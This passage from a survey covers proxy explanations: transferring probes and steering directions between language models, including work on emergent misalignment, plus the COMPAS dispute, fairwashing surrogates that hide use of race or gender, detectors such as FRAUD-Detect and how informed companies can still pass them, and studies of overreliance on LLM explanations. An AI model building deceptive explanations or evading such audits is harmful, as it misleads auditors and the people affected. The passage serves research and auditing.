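But the carried probe also relied on 100 labeled reviews run through the proxy. The labels stay the same whichever model processes the reviews, so anyone who still has them can run the target on the same reviews and build a probe for it directly. Carrying a probe over is most useful when the labeled examples are private or lost and only the proxy's direction is available. Carrying a refusal direction saves nothing, since the target's own direction, built from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovered 97%.

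Armstrong and colleagues tested only single directions. Whether sparse-autoencoder features can be carried in the same way is unknown.

### Earlier maps that failed

In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), three of the same researchers had found that maps between models fail when the subject changes. They measured fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for predictions worse than that. Across 20 pairs of models, maps fitted on TruthfulQA averaged 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions and −3.83 on grade-school math. Maps fitted on the math problems averaged 0.26 on new math problems and −1.73 on TruthfulQA.

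The later study reproduced this failure and showed how to avoid it. Maps each fitted on one of nine datasets averaged 0.48 on that dataset and −1.94 on the others, but a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47. A map fitted on eight of them still failed on the ninth, scoring −0.62. So the two models' activations correspond on each subject, but a map doesn't work on subjects missing from the data it was fitted on.

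The results in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) are harder to explain by coverage. Syed fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, and they then often inserted code into replies to unrelated prompts. Subtracting a direction computed from a model's own activations reduced the number of such replies by 21 to 51 out of 115. In six of the twelve pairings, subtracting a direction mapped from another model reduced the number by 13 to 46. These reductions may not show successful transfer, because in all six pairings a random direction of the same size had at least half the effect.

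One possible cause is the size of the push. In Qwen, random directions had almost no effect at the size of Qwen's own direction, but a large effect at the size of the one mapped from Gemma. Armstrong and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, so it is unclear whether a map fitted on more data would produce directions that work better than random ones.

### Simplified versions of the target

A proxy can also be a simplified version of the target model. Researchers often reduce a model's activations to a few dimensions to see what it is doing, and assume that the reduced model still works the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by running the simplified models on new kinds of input.

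Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer language models on 200,000 sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to choose the closing bracket that matches an opening one at least ten positions earlier. The second layer finds that opening bracket by comparing lists of 32 numbers. The researchers reduced them to the few dimensions along which the lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences.

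With only four dimensions, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied the simplified model would therefore have underestimated what the original could do.

The simplified model often picked a bracket at the wrong depth, but it was usually off by an even number of levels. The strongest dimensions apparently recorded whether a depth was odd or even, which was enough for familiar patterns. The original model seems to have used weaker dimensions, lost in the simplification, to identify the exact depth.

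Another simplification caused the opposite error. The researchers made the second layer use only its highest-scoring position instead of a weighted mixture of positions. This version matched the original except on sequences nested more than 10 deep, where the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified version did slightly better.

The researchers found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified the models' attention heads, which gather information from earlier text, one at a time. Simplifying a head that helps the model repeat words from earlier in the code had the largest effect. The simplified model's predictions for repeated words then matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages.

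More deeply nested Java code caused no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also gives clues to the right bracket. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification on more varied inputs could reduce some of the gaps, much as additional prompts improved the linear maps. But a method that keeps only the strongest dimensions could still discard a feature that varies little overall, even if the model depends on it for unusual inputs.

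## The COMPAS risk score and the dispute over a reconstructed explanation

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts and jails use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. It found that Black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a higher score, even after adjusting for age and criminal record. Rudin objected that ProPublica had described its own model and not COMPAS. That objection is right about the formula, but later attempts to reconstruct COMPAS haven't ruled out a racial gap in the scores, because the public data lack most of the questionnaire answers used to calculate them.

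### What ProPublica measured

LIME requires sending a model altered inputs, which ProPublica couldn't do with COMPAS. Instead, it obtained real defendants' scores, which run from 1 to 10, through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. ProPublica reported that race is not among the 137 questions Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, uses to produce the scores. Northpointe had told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but it withheld the calculations.

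The main regression covered 6,172 defendants and estimated the odds of a medium or high score (5 or above) from these variables:

- race and sex
- age, in three groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45
- the number of prior offenses
- whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanor
- whether the defendant reoffended within two years

The last variable can't be part of the COMPAS formula, because nobody knew its value when the software produced the score. It helps answer the separate question of whether people who later behaved alike had received similar scores.

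The coefficient for being Black instead of white was 0.477. Consider a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later ones. The regression gives him this probability of a medium or high score:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.526}} \approx 17.9\%$$

For a Black man with the same record, the exponent falls by 0.477 to 1.049 and the probability is 25.9%. That is 45% higher, which is the figure ProPublica published for Black defendants in general. But the percentage depends on the starting probability. If both men had ten prior offenses, their probabilities would be 76% and 84%, so the Black man's would be only 10% higher. A similar regression for COMPAS's violent-crime score, with 4,020 defendants, produced a figure of 77%.

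ProPublica also compared error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. These figures come from COMPAS's actual scores and the defendants' later records, not from a proxy, so a fault in the regression doesn't affect them. The 2020 paper *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* therefore goes too far in attributing the whole scandal to a flawed explanation of a black box.

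Error rates can't show what causes the difference, though. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by this measure. Northpointe objected that ProPublica had ignored the two groups' different reoffending rates. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica answered partly by pointing to its regression, which adjusts for reoffending. So the regression still matters for interpreting the error rates.

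### How a wrong form for age can look like an effect of race

ProPublica wrote in its news story that the regression had "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. A regression does that only if it includes every relevant difference between the groups, in the right form. Rudin argued that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a paper by criminologists, had also concluded that ProPublica's statistics failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

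Suppose a formula uses only age, giving a 20-year-old 8 points and a 24-year-old 4 points. The data contain ten Black and ten white defendants, and the Black defendants are mostly younger.

| Age | Score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

1. The average score is (8 × 8 + 2 × 4)/10 = 7.2 for the Black defendants and (2 × 8 + 8 × 4)/10 = 4.8 for the white ones.
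2. An analyst who puts everyone under 25 in one age group has given all twenty people the same age.
3. Race is then the only variable left that differs between them, so the regression attributes the whole gap of 2.4 points to race.
4. If the analyst enters exact ages, the gap disappears, because people of the same age have the same score.

Using exact ages doesn't help if the analyst fits a straight line to a curved formula. Suppose the score is 8 at age 20 and 4 at both 30 and 40. The Black defendants are 20 and 40, and the white defendants are all 30. A straight line through the Black defendants' scores passes through 6 at age 30, where the white defendants score 4. The analyst would find a race effect of 2 points, although the formula again uses only age.

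A missing input can produce the same error even when age is handled correctly. If the formula adds 2 points for having no job, and 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants are unemployed, the average gap is 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.6 points. In a regression without employment data, this gap will appear as an effect of race. In this case Black defendants do get higher scores on average than white defendants of the same age and record, but the job question causes the difference. An official who wanted to close the gap would have to change that question, since the formula has no race variable to remove.

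These errors happen by accident, but researchers have also built surrogates that mislead on purpose, some of them for COMPAS data.

### The attempt to recover the age formula

Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violent score as a sum of five terms. The score falls with age and age at first arrest, and rises with three subscales that cover past violence, education and work, and failure to comply with court orders or supervision. Each subscale is built from several answers. Rudin and colleagues checked the age term against the Broward data, using the raw scores that COMPAS converts to the scale of 1 to 10.

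1. Plot every defendant's raw score against age.
2. Find the lowest scores at each age. They should belong to people whose first arrest is the current one and who have no points on any subscale, so only age determines their scores.
3. See whether these lowest scores form a straight line, as the guide's formula implies.
4. Subtract the age effect from everyone's score, and try to predict the remainder with and without race.

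Plotted against age, the lowest scores formed a curve, with the violent score falling by about 0.205 points per year up to age 22 but by only 0.026 per year after 48. On that curve an 18-year-old scores 0.92 points more than a 24-year-old with the same record, yet ProPublica's regression puts them in the same age group. The groups were too coarse to capture this difference, and that could have inflated the race coefficient if Black defendants were younger than white defendants within each group.

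The method depends on finding, at nearly every age, someone with no points on any subscale. The researchers could largely check whether a person had no points for criminal history, but not for education, work or drug use. They fitted the curve for the general score to only 100 people and the curve for the violent score to only 92.

The table shows the models' typical error, in raw points, when predicting what was left of the COMPAS score after removing age. All the models also used criminal history.

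| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violent, without race | Violent, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

Rudin and colleagues conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. They write that race doesn't improve the predictions, but including race reduces the error in all eight comparisons, by 2% to 3%.

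A small improvement in prediction can also reflect a gap in scores that matters to defendants. In a linear model, adding a yes-or-no variable with coefficient $\beta$ lowers the mean squared error by at most $\beta^2/4$. In the first row, the squared error falls from 0.573² to 0.562², or by 0.0125, so $\beta$ must be at least about 0.22 points. On the researchers' curve for the general score, that equals the effect of being four years younger for defendants under 33. This calculation is rough because it treats race as a single yes-or-no variable and ignores the difference between fitted and held-out data. The gap could come entirely from missing answers about work or education, so it isn't evidence that the formula uses race. But it is compatible with ProPublica's finding that Black defendants with similar records tend to score higher.

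The researchers had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items used for the general score and 11 of the 26 used for the violent score, with nothing on education, work or drug use. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of the remainder. Rudin and colleagues suggest that COMPAS may instead rely on answers related to poverty, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. That could disadvantage Black defendants even if no question asked about race.

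They also found a defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest possible risk score for violence. Without the formula, they couldn't determine whether the cause was a typing error, bad public records or the formula itself.

### A test for missing inputs

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) had already found statistical signs of the missing inputs. In *Distill-and-Compare*, they fitted one readable model to COMPAS scores and another of the same type to whether defendants reoffended. The model of the scores assigned more risk to Black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the model of reoffending did. The effect of prior offenses was mostly the same in both models.

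They compared the two models' errors to test whether the data were complete. If an input affects both the score and reoffending but is missing from the data, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. The errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for three other risk scores. The COMPAS correlation is weak, and it doesn't show which inputs are missing.

Their other results also suggest that the data are incomplete. Every kind of model they tried, from linear models to random forests, missed the COMPAS score by about 2 points on its 10-point scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, so a larger sample would not have helped much.

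The same method worked when the data contained the score's inputs. For a police score with a known formula, the surrogate recovered all three weights exactly. For a Chicago Police score, Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate 16 features, including the eight that the police said they used. The surrogate assigned no importance to the other eight, which included race and sex. A surrogate can therefore distinguish race from its correlates only when the data include those correlates.

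Rudin and colleagues make this criticism of Tan's COMPAS model too. If age correlates with an unmeasured answer, the surrogate will use age in its place and misstate the effect of both. Their own method avoids this problem only if their assumptions about the lowest scores are right, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify those assumptions.

### Replies from the company and ProPublica

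Northpointe called ProPublica's regressions misspecified. ProPublica replied that its model was meant to find a relationship between race and high scores, not to predict who would reoffend. It found that Black defendants had higher odds of a high score, and that age, gender and criminal history couldn't explain the difference. This exchange came before Rudin's objection, and ProPublica's reply doesn't address the age problem, because two defendants the regression treats as similar may be several years apart in age.

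Equivant, the company, has also disputed how outsiders describe its formula. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it said that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs. Six inputs can be consistent with the 26 items if one input is a subscale made from many answers.

In 2020, Jackson and Mendoza replied to Rudin and colleagues on the company's behalf. They called the equation in the guide an informal description and said that explaining how the variables are transformed was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker, in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), took this as a sign that age may indeed enter the formula nonlinearly. If so, the published formula had misled them much as ProPublica's assumption about age misled ProPublica.

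Jackson and Mendoza made two technical points about the reconstruction:

- COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the general score became somewhat clearer. Part of the weak dependence they had reported may therefore have come from counting the wrong thing.
- The researchers had tested whether any age effect remained by removing age from their models, but they had left in age at first arrest. For someone arrested for the first time, the two are the same. Rudin and colleagues answered that they could find no dependence on age at first arrest, but this doesn't show that the models without age had no information about it.

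### What an audit can establish without the formula

Regressions with and without race can both predict the scores well. Comparing their fidelity won't determine which is closer to the COMPAS formula, since both may be using stand-ins for questionnaire answers that neither includes. An auditor can enter age more finely and report how much the race coefficient changes. This would test the problem with age directly, but it wouldn't show what the missing answers contribute.

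An auditor who wants to know whether a score makes more errors for one group can compare the scores with actual outcomes and doesn't need a surrogate. But to find out which question causes a gap between groups, the auditor has to obtain the inputs or recalculate scores with one answer changed.

According to Jackson and Mendoza, every agency that uses COMPAS already has full access to the variables and the scoring process. If that is right, a county could do the recalculation itself, but defendants can't. In *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, a case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing, Wisconsin's supreme court required reports containing the score to include a warning that its proprietary nature had prevented disclosure of how the factors are weighted.

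The company now markets a revised tool, COMPAS-R Core. In *Behind-the-Scenes*, equivant calls it transparent and says that customers wanted the weight of each item to be clear and easy to explain, but the announcement doesn't list the weights. If they became public, nobody would need a surrogate to learn whether employment or education raises a defendant's score. The effect on defendants would still need study because, as *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* points out, such scores only inform decisions about people.

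## Surrogates that hide what a model uses

A company can mislead people on purpose by searching for rules that reproduce its model's decisions without mentioning the features people object to. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this for a bail classifier that used race and gender. Their surrogate gave the same answer as the classifier for 98.2% of held-out defendants. Of the law students who saw the classifier's real rules, 9.1% said they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the surrogate's rules.

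### Desired, ambivalent and prohibited features

The data came from several US state courts and described about 32,000 defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record had 37 features, and a defendant counted as risky if they had fled or committed a new crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. Their theory sorts features into three groups:

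- Desired features are those that users expect a model to use. The students' top choices were previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.
- Prohibited features are those that users expect a model to leave out. The students' top choices were race and gender.
- Ambivalent features are those that users don't mind either way.

An acceptable explanation includes the desired features and omits the prohibited ones. The theory assumes that users will trust a model if its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity.

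The researchers then built a classifier they expected the students to reject. It used race and gender and ignored the two desired features. One of its rules labeled Black men who did not pay rent as risky. The classifier was itself a list of if-then rules, so students could read it and say whether they trusted it. It classified 83.3% of held-out defendants correctly.

To explain the classifier, the researchers adapted MUSE, a method that picks a short list of if-then rules from a large pool, favoring simple lists with high fidelity. They removed from the pool every rule that mentioned race or gender, and rewarded lists for each desired feature they included. The surrogate therefore cited missed court dates, which the classifier ignored.

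### How a surrogate can leave race out

The proof that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead works like the lending example with income and home ownership. A desired feature and a prohibited one always have the same value, so the explanation can use the desired feature while the model uses the prohibited one.

Real features seldom match so exactly. A second theorem covers cases where the other features contain enough information to reconstruct the prohibited ones approximately. Let $L(f,g)$ be the share of cases on which $f$ and $g$ disagree, so that fidelity is $1-L$. Let $B$ be the classifier and $E$ its best explanation of any kind. Let $B_+$ be the closest model to $B$ that uses the desired features and no prohibited ones, and $E_+$ the best acceptable explanation of $B_+$. Then

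$$L(E_+,B)\;\le\;L(E,B)+2\varepsilon_R+\varepsilon_A$$

The term $\varepsilon_R = L(B_+,B)$ is small when other features can stand in for the prohibited ones. The term $\varepsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost by requiring the explanation of $B_+$ to be acceptable. It should be close to zero, because $B_+$ doesn't use the prohibited features. If the right-hand side is below the error that users tolerate, some explanation would lead them to trust a model they would reject if they could see inside it.

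The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree about a case, any third model must disagree with at least one of them, so $L(f,g)\le L(f,h)+L(h,g)$. Applying this inequality twice produces the two $\varepsilon_R$ terms.

Here is an invented example in which postcode stands in for race. A classifier labels every Black defendant risky and every white defendant not risky. The city has two postcodes:

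| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 480 | 20 |
| White defendants | 10 | 490 |

The rule "risky if the defendant lives in North" agrees with the classifier on 480 + 490 = 970 of the 1,000 defendants, a fidelity of 97%. Suppose users prohibit race, allow postcode and have no desired features. The postcode rule is then the best acceptable model, so $\varepsilon_R = 0.03$. The rule and the classifier are each simple enough to serve as their own explanation, so the other two terms are zero. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.06, and the actual error is 0.03. If Black and white defendants were equally likely to live in either postcode, the rule would agree with the classifier on only half the defendants, and a surrogate would need race to do better.

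The rule hides the classifier's use of race, but anyone who counts the rule's predictions by race will see that it labels 96% of Black defendants and 2% of white defendants risky.

### What the law students trusted

Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier's real rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, along with its fidelity. The researchers told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it, and why.

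| Shown to students | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The claim that a misleading explanation increased trust 9.8 times comes from comparing the last row with the first. The percentages fit groups of about ten people, with 1 of 11 students trusting the classifier itself and 8 of 9 trusting it after reading the third explanation. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but one more trusting student in the first group would have halved the ratio to 4.9.

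Omitting race and gender made the largest difference, and most students gave reasons consistent with this. The study is too small to show that adding the desired features increased trust further, because the gap between 70% and 88% could come from one or two people. Fidelity can't explain the results, because the second explanation had the highest fidelity of the three, yet almost nobody trusted the model after reading it.

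The students' answers were reasonable, since they had a list of unobjectionable rules and a high fidelity score but could not test the classifier. The remaining six students used an interactive version of MUSE, which can show how a model treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the classifier. Six people are too few to establish that interaction solves the problem, and a company that wanted to mislead people would be unlikely to offer such a tool.

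### Fairwashing

A surrogate can also hide the unequal outcomes that the postcode rule left visible. Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model with a surrogate that treats groups more equally than the model does. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the practice and LaundryML, an algorithm for finding such surrogates. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) measured how much fidelity a company would have to give up to fairwash a model.

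A surrogate can hide much of a gap in approval rates with little loss of fidelity. In an invented example, a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate copies these decisions, except that it refuses 8 of the approved men and approves 8 of the refused women, so it approves 52 men and 48 women. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 4, yet the surrogate still agrees with the lender on 184 of 200 applicants, a fidelity of 92%. When the groups are equal in size, each percentage point removed from the gap lowers fidelity by at least half a point.

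Aïvodji and colleagues trained a neural network, a random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost on each of four datasets. They used two thirds of each dataset for training and divided the rest equally between a test set and what they call the suing group, the people to whom the company has to explain its decisions about them. They then fitted logistic regressions, decision trees and rule lists as surrogates for each model, using its decisions about the suing group. They fitted each surrogate to match the model as closely as possible while keeping the surrogate's own unfairness below a set limit, and they tried 300 limits.

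The researchers measured unfairness in four ways. Statistical parity compares how often two groups get a positive prediction. Predictive equality compares false-positive rates, equal opportunity compares true-positive rates, and equalized odds compares both. The table shows the models' gaps in statistical parity. The last column gives a level of fidelity that logistic-regression surrogates exceeded while showing less than half the model's unfairness. This held for each of the four measures.

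| Dataset | What the models predict | Groups compared | Models' gap, in points | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | income above $50,000 | women and men | 16–17 | over 92% |
| Bank Marketing | opening a term deposit | ages 30–60 and others | 9–10 | over 96% |
| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 24–28 | over 81% |
| Default Credit | defaulting on a credit card | women and men | 2–3 | over 90% |

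The models trained on the COMPAS data predict reoffending directly, so these results have no bearing on the dispute over Northpointe's formula.

Adult Income is the most worrying case, because the surrogates hid at least half of a large gap and still had high fidelity. On Default Credit the gap was only 2 or 3 points, so halving it hid only about one point. The gap was largest on COMPAS, but a surrogate with 81% fidelity disagrees with the model on nearly one defendant in five, which might make an auditor suspicious. Surrogates without a fairness limit did only slightly better, though, so low fidelity wouldn't reveal that a surrogate had been manipulated.

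### A surrogate that also fits other models

An auditor may not catch a manipulated surrogate by trying it on people other than those the company designed it for. Aïvodji and colleagues evaluated their surrogates on a test set that had played no part in fitting them. The surrogates were about as fair as before and imitated the model about as accurately, and only a fraction showed a considerable drop in fidelity.

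Another check is to try the surrogate on a different model. Companies update their models often, and a surrogate tailored to the old model might not match the new one. The researchers simulated such an update.

1. Choose one of the four models as the old model.
2. Fit a surrogate to its decisions about the suing group, with an unfairness limit of 0.03, 0.05 or 0.1.
3. Treat the other three models as possible replacements, and measure how often the surrogate matches each one's decisions about the same people.
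4. Repeat with each of the other models as the old one.

In one case, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the neural network trained on Adult Income, with unfairness, measured by predictive equality, limited to 0.05. Its predictions matched the neural network's for 95% of people, the random forest's for 95%, AdaBoost's for 94% and XGBoost's for 93%. Transfer failed for some other combinations of model and unfairness limit.

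This example shows transfer more clearly than deception, because the neural network's own gap in predictive equality was only 0.06, so a limit of 0.05 required little change. The transfer results are stronger evidence when combined with the earlier experiment, in which surrogates hid half of much larger gaps.

The inequality behind Lakkaraju and Bastani's theorem explains why surrogates transfer. Suppose the neural network and XGBoost give the same answer for 96% of people. A surrogate that matches the neural network on 95% must then match XGBoost on at least 91%, whether or not it shows what either model uses. High fidelity across several models therefore shows mainly that the models make similar predictions. The surrogate could still be useful for forecasting XGBoost's decisions, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that XGBoost is fair, because it could understate the unfairness of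 both models.

### Reporting the range of unfairness

Fairwashing is possible because many surrogates match a model about equally well but differ in their fairness across groups. Statisticians call a set of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring the range of unfairness within this set, using an optimization method to find the least and most unfairness a surrogate can have at a given fidelity.

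Suppose a lender presents a surrogate with 95% fidelity and a gap of 3 points. If surrogates with that fidelity can have gaps anywhere from 1 to 18 points, the lender could have picked one with a small gap, so we learn little from the 3 points. If the possible gaps run only from 2 to 4, the lender had almost no choice. In the experiments, the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which matches the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

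The range measures how easily a company could cheat, and an honest company may have a wide range too. The range also depends on the type of surrogate and the fidelity an auditor demands. The study covered only yes-or-no predictions and comparisons between two groups.

To compute the range, an auditor needs the model's decisions and each person's group, which are enough to calculate the model's own gap in approval rates without a surrogate. The range is therefore less useful for measuring that gap than for deciding whether to accept a company's surrogate as evidence of fairness at all.

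### Detecting a manipulated surrogate

In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues developed FRAUD-Detect, the first method for detecting fairwashing. It compares the kinds of errors a surrogate makes for each group. The table applies this comparison to the invented lender, which approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women.

| | Honest surrogate, men | Honest surrogate, women | Fairwashed surrogate, men | Fairwashed surrogate, women |
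|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves, among those the lender approved | 57 of 60 (95%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 52 of 60 (87%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Approves, among those the lender refused | 2 of 40 (5%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| Approves in total | 59 | 41 | 52 | 48 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% | 92% | 92% |

Fidelity is the same for men and women in both cases, so comparing it between groups would reveal nothing. The difference is in the first two rows, where the fairwashed surrogate's errors all go against men and in favor of women, which narrows the gap. FRAUD-Detect measures such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two groups' rates are identical and grows as they move apart. If the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed.

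The honest surrogate also understates the gap, at 18 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable in practice. If a surrogate approves a share $T$ of the people the model approved and a share $F$ of those it refused, and both shares are the same for every group, then

$$\text{surrogate's gap} = \text{model's gap}\times(T-F)$$

Here that is 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18. Only a perfect surrogate or a fair model would remove the difference, so an understated gap doesn't prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

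In tests on the COMPAS data, halving a decision tree's gap raised the divergence fourfold. The researchers also looked for the fairest surrogate that a company could present if it knew about the test. For an AdaBoost model with a gap of 21.4 points, a surrogate with no gap could pass at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap that could pass was 10.7 points, so the company could still conceal half the gap, although the researchers describe the detector as robust to an informed company. A lower threshold would leave less room for concealment but could also flag surrogates built honestly that happen to imitate the model better for one group.

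Manipulation is harder to detect when the explanation is true. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed a decision. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender that tells a rejected woman she needed a higher income and two more years of work. The lender doesn't tell her that the model would also have accepted her if she had identified as male. Both explanations are correct, so checking the first against the model finds no error. The paper found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't detect such selection, because ordinary changes in settings altered the explanations more than deliberate selection did. It recommends standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch manipulation afterward.

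Feature attributions may be easier to check. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated an attack that modifies a discriminatory model so that LIME and SHAP rate the discriminatory feature as unimportant. A metric called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Examining the model's decisions directly can also mislead, since a company may supply doctored records. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies such manipulation and statistical tests for detecting it.

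### When people rely on explanations from elsewhere

The students in the bail study said whether they would deploy a model but didn't use it to make decisions, and the study didn't test whether people notice a poor explanation. An earlier experiment with 327 participants, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), suggests that they sometimes do. Low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a system with medium accuracy, while high-fidelity ones did not. Both kinds reduced trust in a very accurate system. Explanations therefore don't always increase trust, but the bail surrogates had such high fidelity that users would rarely have seen them fail.

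Few studies test explanations that come from something other than the model that made the decision. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, came close by having a Llama model write explanations for answers that the researchers had chosen. Each of 205 participants saw 10 correct and 30 incorrect answers to exam questions. They rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

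In about 65% of the ratings, participants relied mainly on the explanation. In these cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The paper's statement that trust was nearly identical therefore applies only to the first group of ratings. People who recognized a wrong answer would tend to say they had used their own knowledge, which leaves the harder cases in the first group. Every condition included explanations, so the study can't show how much trust they added.

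Text from an outside model can also make an existing explanation more convincing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated their understanding and trust higher when visual explanations came with text written by a language model. These ratings don't show whether the extra trust was justified.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's own explanations with outside ones. Participants answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5, whose answers were right 60% of the time. Each group had 20 people.

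| Shown with the model's answer | Participants' accuracy | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Model's own explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 47.0% | 35.0% |

The model's own explanations helped most, although the groups' trust ratings didn't differ significantly. This isn't clear evidence that an explanation has to come from the model itself, because the expert explanations came from an earlier study and may have differed in clarity or length. Participants did rate the model's explanations as clearer.

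The same researchers found no such benefit for visual puzzles. In a study with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but participants' confidence rose only after they saw it.

In a larger study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Again, none of the styles significantly changed accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often, and much of the increase in reliance across the explanation groups was on wrong predictions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large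 Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

In the study by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o explained its own predictions, so overreliance isn't limited to proxy explanations. The results may differ from the LSAT results because of what readers can check. Readers can compare each step of an argument about a logic question with the question itself, but they can't tell from a plausible story about a student's study habits whether that student will pass.
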